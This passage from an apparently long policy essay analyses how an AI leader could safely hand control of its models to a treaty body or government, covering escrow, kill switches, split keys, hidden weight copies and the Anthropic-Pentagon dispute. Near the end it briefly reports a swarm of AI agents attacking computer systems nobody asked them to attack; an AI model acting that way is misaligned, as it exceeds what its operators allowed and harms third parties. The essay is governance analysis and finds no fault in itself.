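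South Africa's promise may have lasted because it had no expiry date, because the court had shown early on that it would overrule politicians, and because the government wanted investment from businesses that white South Africans largely owned. Two cases are too few to say which mattered most. De Klerk's party lost its guaranteed cabinet seats three years early, but only because it walked out in 1996.

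### The promises people forget

Ukraine and Libya come up in almost every discussion of disarmament because both cases ended badly. Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up Soviet nuclear weapons and received nearly identical assurances in Budapest on the same day as Ukraine. Russia has not attacked either, so it has broken its promise not to attack in one case out of three. Statistical studies of civil wars, which include the forgotten successes, also give a more hopeful picture of guarantees.

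But Kazakhstan and Belarus may have stayed safe because of their good relations with Russia rather than the promise. Möser notes in the forum with Pifer and colleagues that how readily each of the three countries disarmed depended a great deal on its relationship with Russia. Good relations probably also gave Russia less reason to attack. And when Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions broke the memorandum's promise about economic pressure, the US embassy replied that the memorandum was not legally binding.

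None of these actors was in nearly as strong a position as a country that leads in AI. Ukraine held weapons it could not launch, Libya had a failing programme, and the white governments faced war or sanctions they could not endure for ever. Like many of the rebels in the civil-war studies, they may have accepted a poor promise because their alternatives were worse. The choices Ukraine and Libya made therefore do not suggest that the United States would settle for as little.

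### Expiry dates and enforcers

Zimbabwe is the clearest evidence of what happens when a guarantee expires. The seats and the property clause lasted as long as changing them required a unanimous vote, and Parliament changed both within a year of that rule's end. Such a promise is useful to people who can leave before it expires, as many white Zimbabweans did in the 1980s. A country cannot leave, so it would need some other protection by then.

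What happens when a guarantee expires also matters. In Zimbabwe, each expiry made it easier for the majority to change the rules. At Intelsat, the interim terms would have stayed in force until enough members, including the United States, agreed on new ones. Forethought's treaty is also interim, and a leader would be much safer under it if the old terms stayed in force until the leader accepted new ones.

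Promises can also last a long time without an enforcer. Russia did not invade Ukraine until 19 years after the Budapest Memorandum, and Britain kept to its letter to Libya for almost five. Those years are weak evidence that the promises restrained either country, because both may have had no wish to attack for most of that time. The documents did not stop them once they found a reason to use force.

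South Africa had an enforcer with authority over both sides. A company that hands its AI to its own government might have one too, if the courts stay independent. A country that hands its AI to a new treaty body would be closer to Ukraine's position, especially if the states that guarantee its safety also run the body.

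## What AI proposals and existing law offer the actor that hands over

Ukraine had no nuclear warheads left after the last ones were removed in June 1996. A country that handed over its AI models could keep a copy of every file. Its engineers would still know how to train new models, and some of the chips would probably stay on its territory. The country may therefore have a better fallback than Ukraine did, and others may not be able to detect part of it.

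### Copies that nobody can rule out

At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. The leader would need chips to run its copy, but far fewer than it needed to train the model. The copy would become less useful as the recipient's models improved.

A secret copy can serve as insurance, but it is a poor deterrent because the recipient does not know about it. A leader that announced its copy to deter the recipient would be admitting that it had broken the agreement. If inspectors found the copy first, the recipient could punish the leader with a justification that other countries might well accept.

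An honest leader, by contrast, cannot prove that no copy exists. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem with American promises of restraint. Rivals would have to be confident that the AI systems they knew about were harmless and that there were no others. Checking for others might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. After a handover, the recipient would want the same assurances from the former leader.

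Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader kept a copy, and its inspections would find a hidden copy 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the recipient should still put the chance at about 29%. For that chance to fall to 5%, the inspections would have to find a hidden copy about 95% of the time. An honest leader could therefore face years of intrusive searches, and perhaps limits on where its engineers may work, without ever removing the suspicion. A leader that expects to be suspected anyway has more reason to keep a copy.

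The actor that hands over its models could be legally allowed to keep a copy with a third party, who would return it if the recipient broke specified promises. Some software suppliers already use a similar arrangement, leaving their source code with an escrow agent who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. Knowing about the copy could deter the recipient from breaking its promises. But the third party would need regular deposits of newer models for the copy to remain useful, and the actor might use the returned models to attack as well as to protect itself.

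### Forethought's treaty, clause by clause

Forethought's draft treaty, which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote in January 2026, gives the United States 52% of the shares in the project. The other eight founding members get 15% between them. The treaty reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, and other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23%. Votes are proportional to shares, except that companies cannot vote.

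The United States could win any ordinary decision alone. Approving training runs above the treaty's limit seems to be an ordinary decision, since the draft does not list it among the major ones. If so, the United States could approve American companies' large training runs over its partners' objections, although the companies would have to accept oversight to verify that their models could not automate much of AI research.

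Major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights, limiting what its developers may train it to value, and amending the treaty, need two thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52% and need another 14.7 percentage points. Its eight partners' combined 15 points would be just enough if all of them agreed. Everyone else together would have 48% and could not pass anything without the United States. The partners therefore could not lawfully cut the American share or rewrite the treaty to exclude the United States.

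But some shares carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have at least 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. It could not do so under MacAskill's summary of the plan, which also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits that condition. The United States might give up a lot of legal control or almost none, depending on which version governments adopted and how they counted votes.

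Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision. The United States could therefore block enforcement against itself, and its partners could do the same if they and their allies held more than a third of the votes. The draft does not provide for a court. The outcome of a serious dispute would probably depend on who could physically use the chips and the models.

The United States could seize the data centres on its own soil, which are half of the total, but it could not unlock the models alone. Six of its partners could unlock the models and run them in the foreign half. The plan does not specify whether one country could use the kill switches alone. If so, the United States could shut down the foreign data centres, and any partner could shut down the American ones.

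Copying weakens all of these protections. Six partners that had unlocked the models could move them to data centres without kill switches. Chips in the United States would also need the unlocked weights to run the models, so American engineers might find a way to extract them. MacAskill includes the split key only "if technically feasible".

| Clause | Protection for the United States | Protection for others |
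|---|---|---|
| 52% of the votes | Wins ordinary decisions and can block all others | None |
| Two thirds for major decisions | Can block amendments and enforcement | The United States may need their votes to deploy a model |
| Half the data centres on American soil | Can seize that half | The other half is out of American reach |
| Kill switches | Might be able to disable the foreign half | Might be able to disable the American half |
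| Split key | Fewer than six partners cannot use the models | The United States cannot use the models alone |
| Renegotiation after AGI | Can refuse worse terms, if the old ones then continue | Can ask for a larger share |

With 52% of the votes, the United States would hand over little legal control. MacAskill says the plan would entrench American dominance through a monopoly that the United States "largely controls". Today, though, the United States can run the best models without its partners' consent, and under the plan it could not. By that measure the handover is large, and most of the clauses that make it so are meant to protect others from the United States.

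American AI companies would hand over far more than the US government would. They could no longer train the most capable models without permission, and the project would own whatever they built for it. They could buy shares, but without voting rights. Their main protection would be the US government, which could outvote everyone else on ordinary matters but might not vote in the companies' interest.

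### Selling shares or building a single laboratory

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, proposed a looser arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI under rules set by their government, and investors worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom also wants stronger corporate governance and measures to reduce the risk of a government expropriating shareholders.

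This appeals to the leader because investors pay while it is still in control, so it does not have to trust anyone to compensate it later. The investors face the commitment problem instead. A foreign pension fund that owned 2% of an American AI company, for example, would depend on the United States not to confiscate its shares or tax away the profits. Outsiders would gain control only if they bought enough voting shares, and even then the company would remain subject to American law.

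The plan is safer for the leader because the leader hands over so little. Foreign shareholders would get richer if the company succeeded, but they could not stop the US government from using the company's models against their countries. Share ownership would not by itself end a race between American and Chinese companies, so it might produce less of the joint gain that makes a handover worth considering.

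*Taking control* and the related MAGIC proposal go to the other extreme, with a single laboratory for the whole world. MAGIC would distribute the benefits equitably among its signatories, but this would give a former leader little power, because it could not lawfully build a competing model if its share did not arrive. Keeping a hidden copy would also be a more serious offence than under Bostrom's plan, since the laboratory's purpose would be to ensure that nobody else had such a model.

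A strict monopoly could still be the better plan if racing is dangerous enough, since a leader that feared a catastrophe would accept a weaker guarantee. But it relies more on the recipient's goodwill than the other two plans do.

### Penalties that bind the recipient

Patell and Guest described how the United States could make its promises to rivals believable, but a recipient could use many of the same tools to make promises to a former leader. Like the escrow in the laboratory experiment, any penalty has to be larger than the gain from cheating, which was 46 in the numerical example.

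Sunk costs, meaning money the recipient spends regardless of what it does later, would not make its promise credible. The other countries might invest heavily in the joint project before the handover to show good faith, but a group that planned to cheat the leader would be just as willing to invest, because it would expect to recover the money afterwards. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs are poorly suited to showing restraint, since an aggressive state has at least as much reason to pay them as a peaceful one.

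Escrow works better because the recipient loses the assets only if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with it.

The first problem with escrow is deciding when to return the assets. If the recipient got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which can stay in escrow indefinitely because their owner can use them remotely. The recipient could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control, and that country would seize or destroy them if the recipient broke its promise. The American half of the data centres in Forethought's proposal would work partly like this, but the United States would both hold the escrow and be protected by it, so it could falsely claim that its partners had cheated and keep the chips.

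It is also hard to decide how much to deposit, because AI could make a sum that is large today trivial later. In the example, a recipient that broke its promise would have 96 left. If half of that were in escrow, it would lose 48, slightly more than the 46 it would save by cheating. If AI then made everything ten times as valuable, the recipient could save 460 by cheating, and a fixed deposit of 48 would no longer deter it. A deposit of half of its chips would keep pace if the chips' value grew with everything else. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts as a possible deposit, since AI cannot make them more abundant.

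Even a deposit of half would deter cheating only if the holder were almost certain to notice the broken promise and act. The recipient would expect to lose the full 48 only if that were certain, and it would gain by cheating if the chance fell below about 96%. Raising the penalty to everything the recipient had would lower the required chance to about 48%.

The third difficulty is that a recipient with very capable AI might be able to take its chips back by force. The holder could make this harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed a breach, but it would have to be willing to provoke the most powerful organisation in the world. If every major country had joined the recipient body, a neutral holder would be even harder to find.

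An automatic penalty would not depend on the holder's courage. Patell and Guest's example is the UN's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Any party to the nuclear deal could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to ensure that the sanctions returned, but not to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. The UN declared the sanctions back in force a month later, although Russia and China rejected the move and said they would not comply.

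A treaty could give a former leader the same right. If the leader reported a serious breach, some of the recipient's chips would lock after 30 days unless the board voted to keep them running. Under Forethought's rules, the United States could use its 52% to block that vote. Locks would work better than sanctions because no other government would have to cooperate. But a former leader could report a false breach to get better terms, so its partners would probably insist on a way to stop the process. A recipient that planned to cheat could use it too.

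Fully automatic penalties are also vulnerable to mistakes and tampering. A lock with a 1% chance of triggering by mistake each year would have a 26% chance of doing so within 30 years. If hospitals and power grids depended on the recipient's models by then, such a mistake could be disastrous for the former leader as well.

### Limits built into the AI

Patell and Guest also discuss technical limits that would make some kinds of betrayal impossible. Developers could train models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or build weapons that work only in certain places. They think geographical limits are relatively hard to cheat, because a weapon only has to detect its own location. A ban on attacking first is much harder to build in, since the weapon would have to determine who started the fighting.

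In a handover, the recipient could train its models not to take part in attacks on the former leader. Forethought's draft suggests a similar rule, that no model should be loyal to a single country or person. Changing the limits on what the models may value would be a major decision, so the United States could veto it. A newly elected government in a partner country therefore could not remove them on its own.

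However, the recipient would still have the weights, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. The former leader would need to check every model in use and every successor, because a safe model might help to train an unsafe one. It might also have to watch for dangerous inventions that work without AI. Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking rules in permanently could also lock in bad rules and make a faulty AI harder to correct.

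Technical limits suit some promises better than others. A model might recognise that it was helping to attack a city, but it would have more trouble judging whether a new tax on AI profits was unfair redistribution, or whether an executive was being prosecuted out of revenge. The former leader could protect itself against exclusion by keeping enough chips and current models on its own territory to go on using AI after a dispute. Money in escrow is better suited to protecting it against redistribution, and a court is better suited to protecting it against punishment.

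### When governments and members change

A change of type is more complicated for an international body than for one country, because any of the nine founding governments in Forethought's project could change at an election, and other countries could join by buying shares.

Having many members could make such changes less dangerous. Suppose each of America's eight partners has a 30% chance at any given time of having a government that wants to break the bargain, and that these chances are independent. Six or more would then want to break it at once only about 1% of the time, so they would rarely have enough parts of the key to use the models against the United States. If each chance were 50%, the figure would be about 14%.

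The governments would probably not change their views independently. All eight would react to the same American tariffs or the same war, and if they always changed together, the risk would be the full 30%. The United States could also cause the change by mistreating them. The split key therefore protects the leader well against one partner's unusual election result, but much less against a general loss of goodwill.

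Kill switches have the opposite problem if any country can use them alone. If each partner independently had a 30% chance of having a government unhappy with the bargain, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. Most unhappy governments would not shut down data centres that their own economies needed, but only one would have to. A rule that any three members could stop the project and any six could start it would protect the leader better against changes of government than giving either power to a single country.

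The power shift is harder to solve by adding members. As the project's models improve, they might help the recipient find flaws in the locks or manage without the chips in escrow. Most of the tools are therefore strongest just after the handover, when the recipient probably has the least reason to cheat. Patell and Guest suggest continuing diplomacy can help with a change of type, because each new government can renew its predecessor's assurances. A new government that repeats a promise has at least shown that it wants to be believed, but it can break the promise as easily as the last one could.

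### What a company can ask of its own government

A company that hands its AI to its own government has protections that no treaty body offers. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation if it takes private property for public use. Courts can also stop a seizure that no law allows. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

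Courts can also hold the government to its contracts. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress changed the rules in 1989, which ruined some of those banks. A former leader would fear a similar change of type. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promise.

But the remedy for a broken government contract is usually money. If a company handed over its models on condition that the government not use them for certain purposes, and the government did so anyway, the company could probably sue for damages but would find it much harder to make the government stop. Compensation for a seizure normally reflects the market value of what the owner lost, and nobody knows the market value of a technology that might transform the economy. A government that had already banned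 a company from selling its best model could argue that the model was worth little.

Congress can also give the president new powers, and some existing ones are broad. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets him require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. It is uncertain whether he could use it to force an AI company to supply models without the company's usual limits on their use.

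### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested some of these protections. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's terms of use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

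Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits, because once it had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. This was a small handover, in which the company gave up control of a copy of its model in return for a promise about its use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the limits with permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance, uses it said its models could not perform safely. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits.

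Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal label followed a few days later. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

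Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within about a month and on August 27 ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban defence contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. She concluded that the stated reason was a pretext, partly because Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger.

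The second court, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling two to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a risk under the other law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

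Both courts considered whether the Pentagon could trust a supplier that keeps its engineers and makes the next version of the product. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Once it was clear that the company could not do this, the government argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Judge Lin found no evidence of this, and noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before use. The majority of the court in Washington thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

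According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one of the judges in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. This is a milder form of the copying problem. A former leader whose engineers still mattered to the recipient could face the same suspicion and could not easily disprove it.

The Pentagon's case has some merit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A democratic government has a much better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. But the Pentagon could have acted on that claim by choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin said it was free to do. She objected to the wider punishment. Vincent (2026), in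 *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that a bipartisan group of former officials think the appeals ruling will "threaten all defense contractors".

The dispute is weak evidence that governments break their promises about AI. The Pentagon asked to change the terms rather than openly ignoring them, and Judge Lin's order contains no sign that it used Claude for a prohibited purpose, although Anthropic would have had difficulty finding out. The dispute is better evidence that a government can punish a company for limits the government once accepted. The government accepted the two limits in 2025 and treated them as grounds for distrust within a year. The president had not changed, but officials had adopted a new policy that every AI contract must allow any lawful use.

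The courts gave Anthropic more than a state could expect from a treaty body. A judge ordered the government to produce its records and suspended most of its measures while the case went on. But no court made the Pentagon keep the limits on use, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the label under the second law, giving more weight to military decisions during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. A company would most need a court's protection when its AI had become decisive for national security, which is also when judges might be least willing to overrule the government.

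Anthropic could also protect itself by threatening to stop supplying new models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, so this threat was weakening there. Other agencies still wanted Anthropic's help with its new model, Mythos, and officials discussed collaborating on it even while the government was defending the ban in court. Anthropic could bargain over Mythos because it still had the weights, the engineers and the chips, whereas a full handover would have left it with only its lawsuits.

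## Fear or greed: what AI leaders have said and done

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits, and the US government refuses to put American AI under an international authority. Both want to keep some control, but outsiders cannot see their deliberations and have to infer their motives from what each leader asks for, accepts and turns down.

### What each motive predicts

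A leader that fears the recipient should ask for protection against it, and resist less when somebody offers that protection. Such a leader should accept transfers that are small or easy to reverse, since a broken promise would do it little harm. It should resist a hostile recipient more than a friendly one. A greedy leader should refuse to hand over control even when offered strong protection, and resist most where control would bring it the largest gains.

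A leader may also be reluctant because it doubts the recipient's competence, worries about an outside rival or does not believe AI is dangerous. Each of these reasons should lead it to ask for something different.

| Why the leader is reluctant | What it should ask for | What should change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the recipient | Vetoes, escrow or a way to leave | A stronger guarantee on the same terms |
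| Greed | A larger share, or control itself | Better terms, or nothing if it wants control itself |
| Doubt about competence | Expert staff and a trial period | A good record on smaller tasks |
| Worry about an outside rival | Limits and inspections for the rival | Proof that the rival is complying |
| Disbelief in the danger | Nothing | Accidents or other evidence of danger |

Some of these predictions fit both motives. A greedy leader, like a fearful one, will accept small or reversible transfers, because it gives up little, and will prefer a friendly recipient, because it can influence one more easily. The size of the gains is also a poor test, because the AI systems that would make a leader richest would probably also give a hostile recipient the most power over it. A fearful leader should therefore want to keep the same systems as a greedy one.

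The kind of protection a leader asks for is better evidence of its motive. An escrow benefits the leader only if the recipient breaks its promise, whereas a majority of the votes lets the leader get its way all the time. A leader that turned down a large escrow and insisted on a majority would probably want more than safety, though it might just doubt that the escrow holder would act.

The clearest test of whether fear or greed drives a leader would be to keep the terms of the handover the same and add a strong guarantee of protection. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out thinking the two motives are equally likely. If a fearful leader would refuse an unprotected handover 90% of the time and a greedy one 95%, a refusal should raise the observer's estimate of the chance of greed from 50% to only 51%. If strong protections lowered those refusal rates to 30% and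 90%, a refusal should raise the estimate to 75%. AI leaders have so far had only vague or unprotected proposals to turn down, so their refusals are weak evidence about either motive.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On September 23, 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people could lose control of the future to it. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that both also wanted the world to prevent one company or country from concentrating the power of AI. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned of AI that escapes human control, a danger that no country could contain alone.

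Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. These measures would limit his company but would not move any models, chips or engineers to an international body. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

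The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He also said that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits.

Under Kratsios's offer, other countries would get benefits without control and would have to trust the United States to keep providing them. The offer resembles what Meng and colleagues call a spoils transfer. A government could make such an offer out of fear, because keeping control would protect it, or out of greed, if it minded sharing benefits less than sharing power. If sincere, the offer is evidence only against the crudest form of greed, in which the United States wants all the gains for itself.

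A fearful government would also be likely to ask for protection. The United States already had some, because as a permanent member of the Security Council it can veto penalties against itself. It could have accepted safeguards that the Council enforced, on the condition that it kept its veto, but Kratsios objected to any new global structure. This counts somewhat against fear as the main motive. However, nobody had offered him a body with defined powers, and a new body might not have preserved the veto, which Baruch's plan would have removed in atomic cases.

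Kratsios had taken a similar position a year earlier, when he told the Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A government might object to central control because it fears how the controller would use its power or because it expects the controller to be incompetent. If it mainly doubted the UN's competence, it could suggest starting with a narrow task, such as testing whether models can help people make biological weapons. ABC News mentions no such suggestion from Kratsios.

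President Trump had also left him little room to negotiate. The day before, Trump had said that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

Britain and France, which convened the meeting, are American allies, and a fearful leader should find them easier to trust than China. But China and Russia are also permanent members of the Security Council and would have influence over most bodies the UN might create, so the meeting did not show whether the United States would hand any control to its allies alone.

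### Beating China and doubting the danger

American politicians often justify their reluctance by pointing to China. Trump has said that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the possible loss of America's edge a national security threat, according to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

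If China were the only worry, the United States should be willing to accept limits that China also had to obey. It might still refuse if it could not verify China's compliance, which is a serious difficulty. But one would then expect American officials to ask for inspections, whereas Kratsios's objection to a new global structure would apply even to one that inspected China thoroughly.

A government that fears only its rival should also be more willing to slow down when it has a large lead. A country a year ahead could pause for six months and still be ahead. Trump says the United States is leading and must not slow down. He may think the lead is too small to risk, or that China would use any pause to catch up. He may also simply want to win by as much as possible.

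A president who wants to "win" at AI may fear what China would do with superior AI, or he may want the winner's power. If he is motivated by fear, he should be fairly content with an enforceable tie, but not if he wants the power. Nobody has offered Trump such a tie, so his remarks about winning are compatible with both motives.

Trump also appears to doubt the danger. In September 2026 he said that "very negative forces" were describing scenarios that would not happen. According to the summary in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he thinks they exaggerate the concerns. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes his call to leave AI "exactly where it is". If he sees little danger, a serious accident would be more likely to change his mind than a stronger guarantee would.

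But his government has not acted as though AI were harmless. It restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, as Rasser described. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the White House with steps to establish an incident hotline with China.

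A hotline transfers no control, and either country can stop using it. A fearful or greedy leader could agree to one, even with a hostile rival, and give up almost nothing. Only a government that was sure nothing could go wrong would see no point in it. The hotline is therefore better evidence that leaders think something could go wrong than that fear or greed drives them.

### Why China asks for shared governance

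At the Security Council meeting, China called for shared global governance of AI, The News International reported. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said all countries should be free to choose their AI technology. He warned against forming a "clique" that forced others to take sides and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He also asked countries to promote open-source models.

Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told the Global Times that governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages, which is a more specific fear of the recipient than Kratsios expressed. The Soviet Union made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan. China has some reason for concern, since Forethought's plan would leave it out of an American-led project.

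But China would also give up less under global limits. The United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity, so a strict worldwide limit on large training runs would restrict it more. A country that is behind can sincerely think such limits are fair and also benefit from them. The Soviet Union was in the same position in 1946, when it proposed destroying all atomic bombs before setting up controls.

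Chinese companies give away the weights of many of their models, more than most American companies do, and they can't take the weights back once others have downloaded them. But a company that publishes its weights keeps its own copy, its chips and its engineers, and it can gain users around the world. None of Fu's proposals would have put China's data centres under UN command. China's position is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead and were asked to hand over control.

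### Companies that ask for a slowdown

The heads of the leading American companies sound much more willing to accept limits than their government does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay dated September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed slowing the rate at which AI models improve, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

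Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, endorsed the call to slow down, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI had said the previous month that it would slow work on its newest model because of cybersecurity concerns. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected and hoped that such voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier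 companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI.

A company motivated by fear should accept a small, reversible transfer of control, such as admitting evaluators. But a company motivated by greed might accept it too, because the evaluators have so little power. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR, which evaluates AI models, "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Karpf also expects evaluators who earn much less than the engineers around them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. A recipient that the leader can dismiss is very safe for the leader but does little to protect anyone else.

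Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has also called for something less reversible, a national law that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. She did so while the company was fighting the same government in court over being labelled a supply chain risk. If Anthropic feared the government above all else, we would expect it to have resisted giving the government more power.

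Fear might still explain the request. The government had shown in June that it could use a sudden order of uncertain legality to stop Anthropic from serving its models. A law could define when the government may intervene and give companies a way to challenge its decisions. Anthropic may have preferred a recipient with clear legal powers to one that made up the rules as it went along. It might also have judged unregulated AI to be more dangerous than its own government.

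Critics see a commercial motive. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his business. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, wrote that what Amodei argues for would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could keep Anthropic in the lead.

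Anthropic's competitors supported a slowdown, which is some evidence against this interpretation. If a slowdown mainly protected Anthropic's lead, Altman should have opposed it. But OpenAI is also among the leaders and might benefit if regulation held back smaller companies and open-source developers. Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly to Anthropic, which is a major customer for his data centres.

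Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than essays. Anthropic risked several billion dollars of revenue when it refused to drop its two limits for the Pentagon, so profit was probably not its only motive. But a company can also give up money to keep control, which counts as greed under the definition used here. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, though critics could reply that a reputation for caution also attracts staff and customers.

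None of these proposals amounts to a full handover. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He now proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a limit would apply where the potential gains are perhaps largest, so a purely greedy leader should resist it. But a greedy leader could accept it much more easily if competitors had to obey it too.

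Amodei mainly asks for protection from rivals. He wants other companies to match Anthropic's commitments, governments to support agreements between companies that might otherwise raise legal problems, and limits on China's access to advanced chips to continue. He shows much less concern about how an international recipient might treat Anthropic, perhaps because he is not proposing to hand over very much.

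### The White House Accord

A week after the Security Council meeting, the US government had an opportunity to take more control of the country's AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration calls AI "Super Intelligence."

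Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called the accord "morally binding" and said federal legislation could follow later. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, wrote that it created no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

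The companies kept their models, their chips and the right to decide what to build, so their signatures are almost no evidence of how they would respond if asked to give up real control. A company driven by fear could have signed because leaving the accord would be easy, and one driven by greed could have signed because it had to give up so little. A company that doubted the danger might have signed to please the president.

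The accord is more interesting as evidence about a possible recipient, the US government. It has more power over these companies than any treaty body could expect to have, and it chose to leave most decisions to them. It may have thought that the companies could manage AI better than officials could, or that stricter rules would help China. Whatever the reason, a leader may keep control partly because the most obvious recipient does not want to run its AI.

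### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

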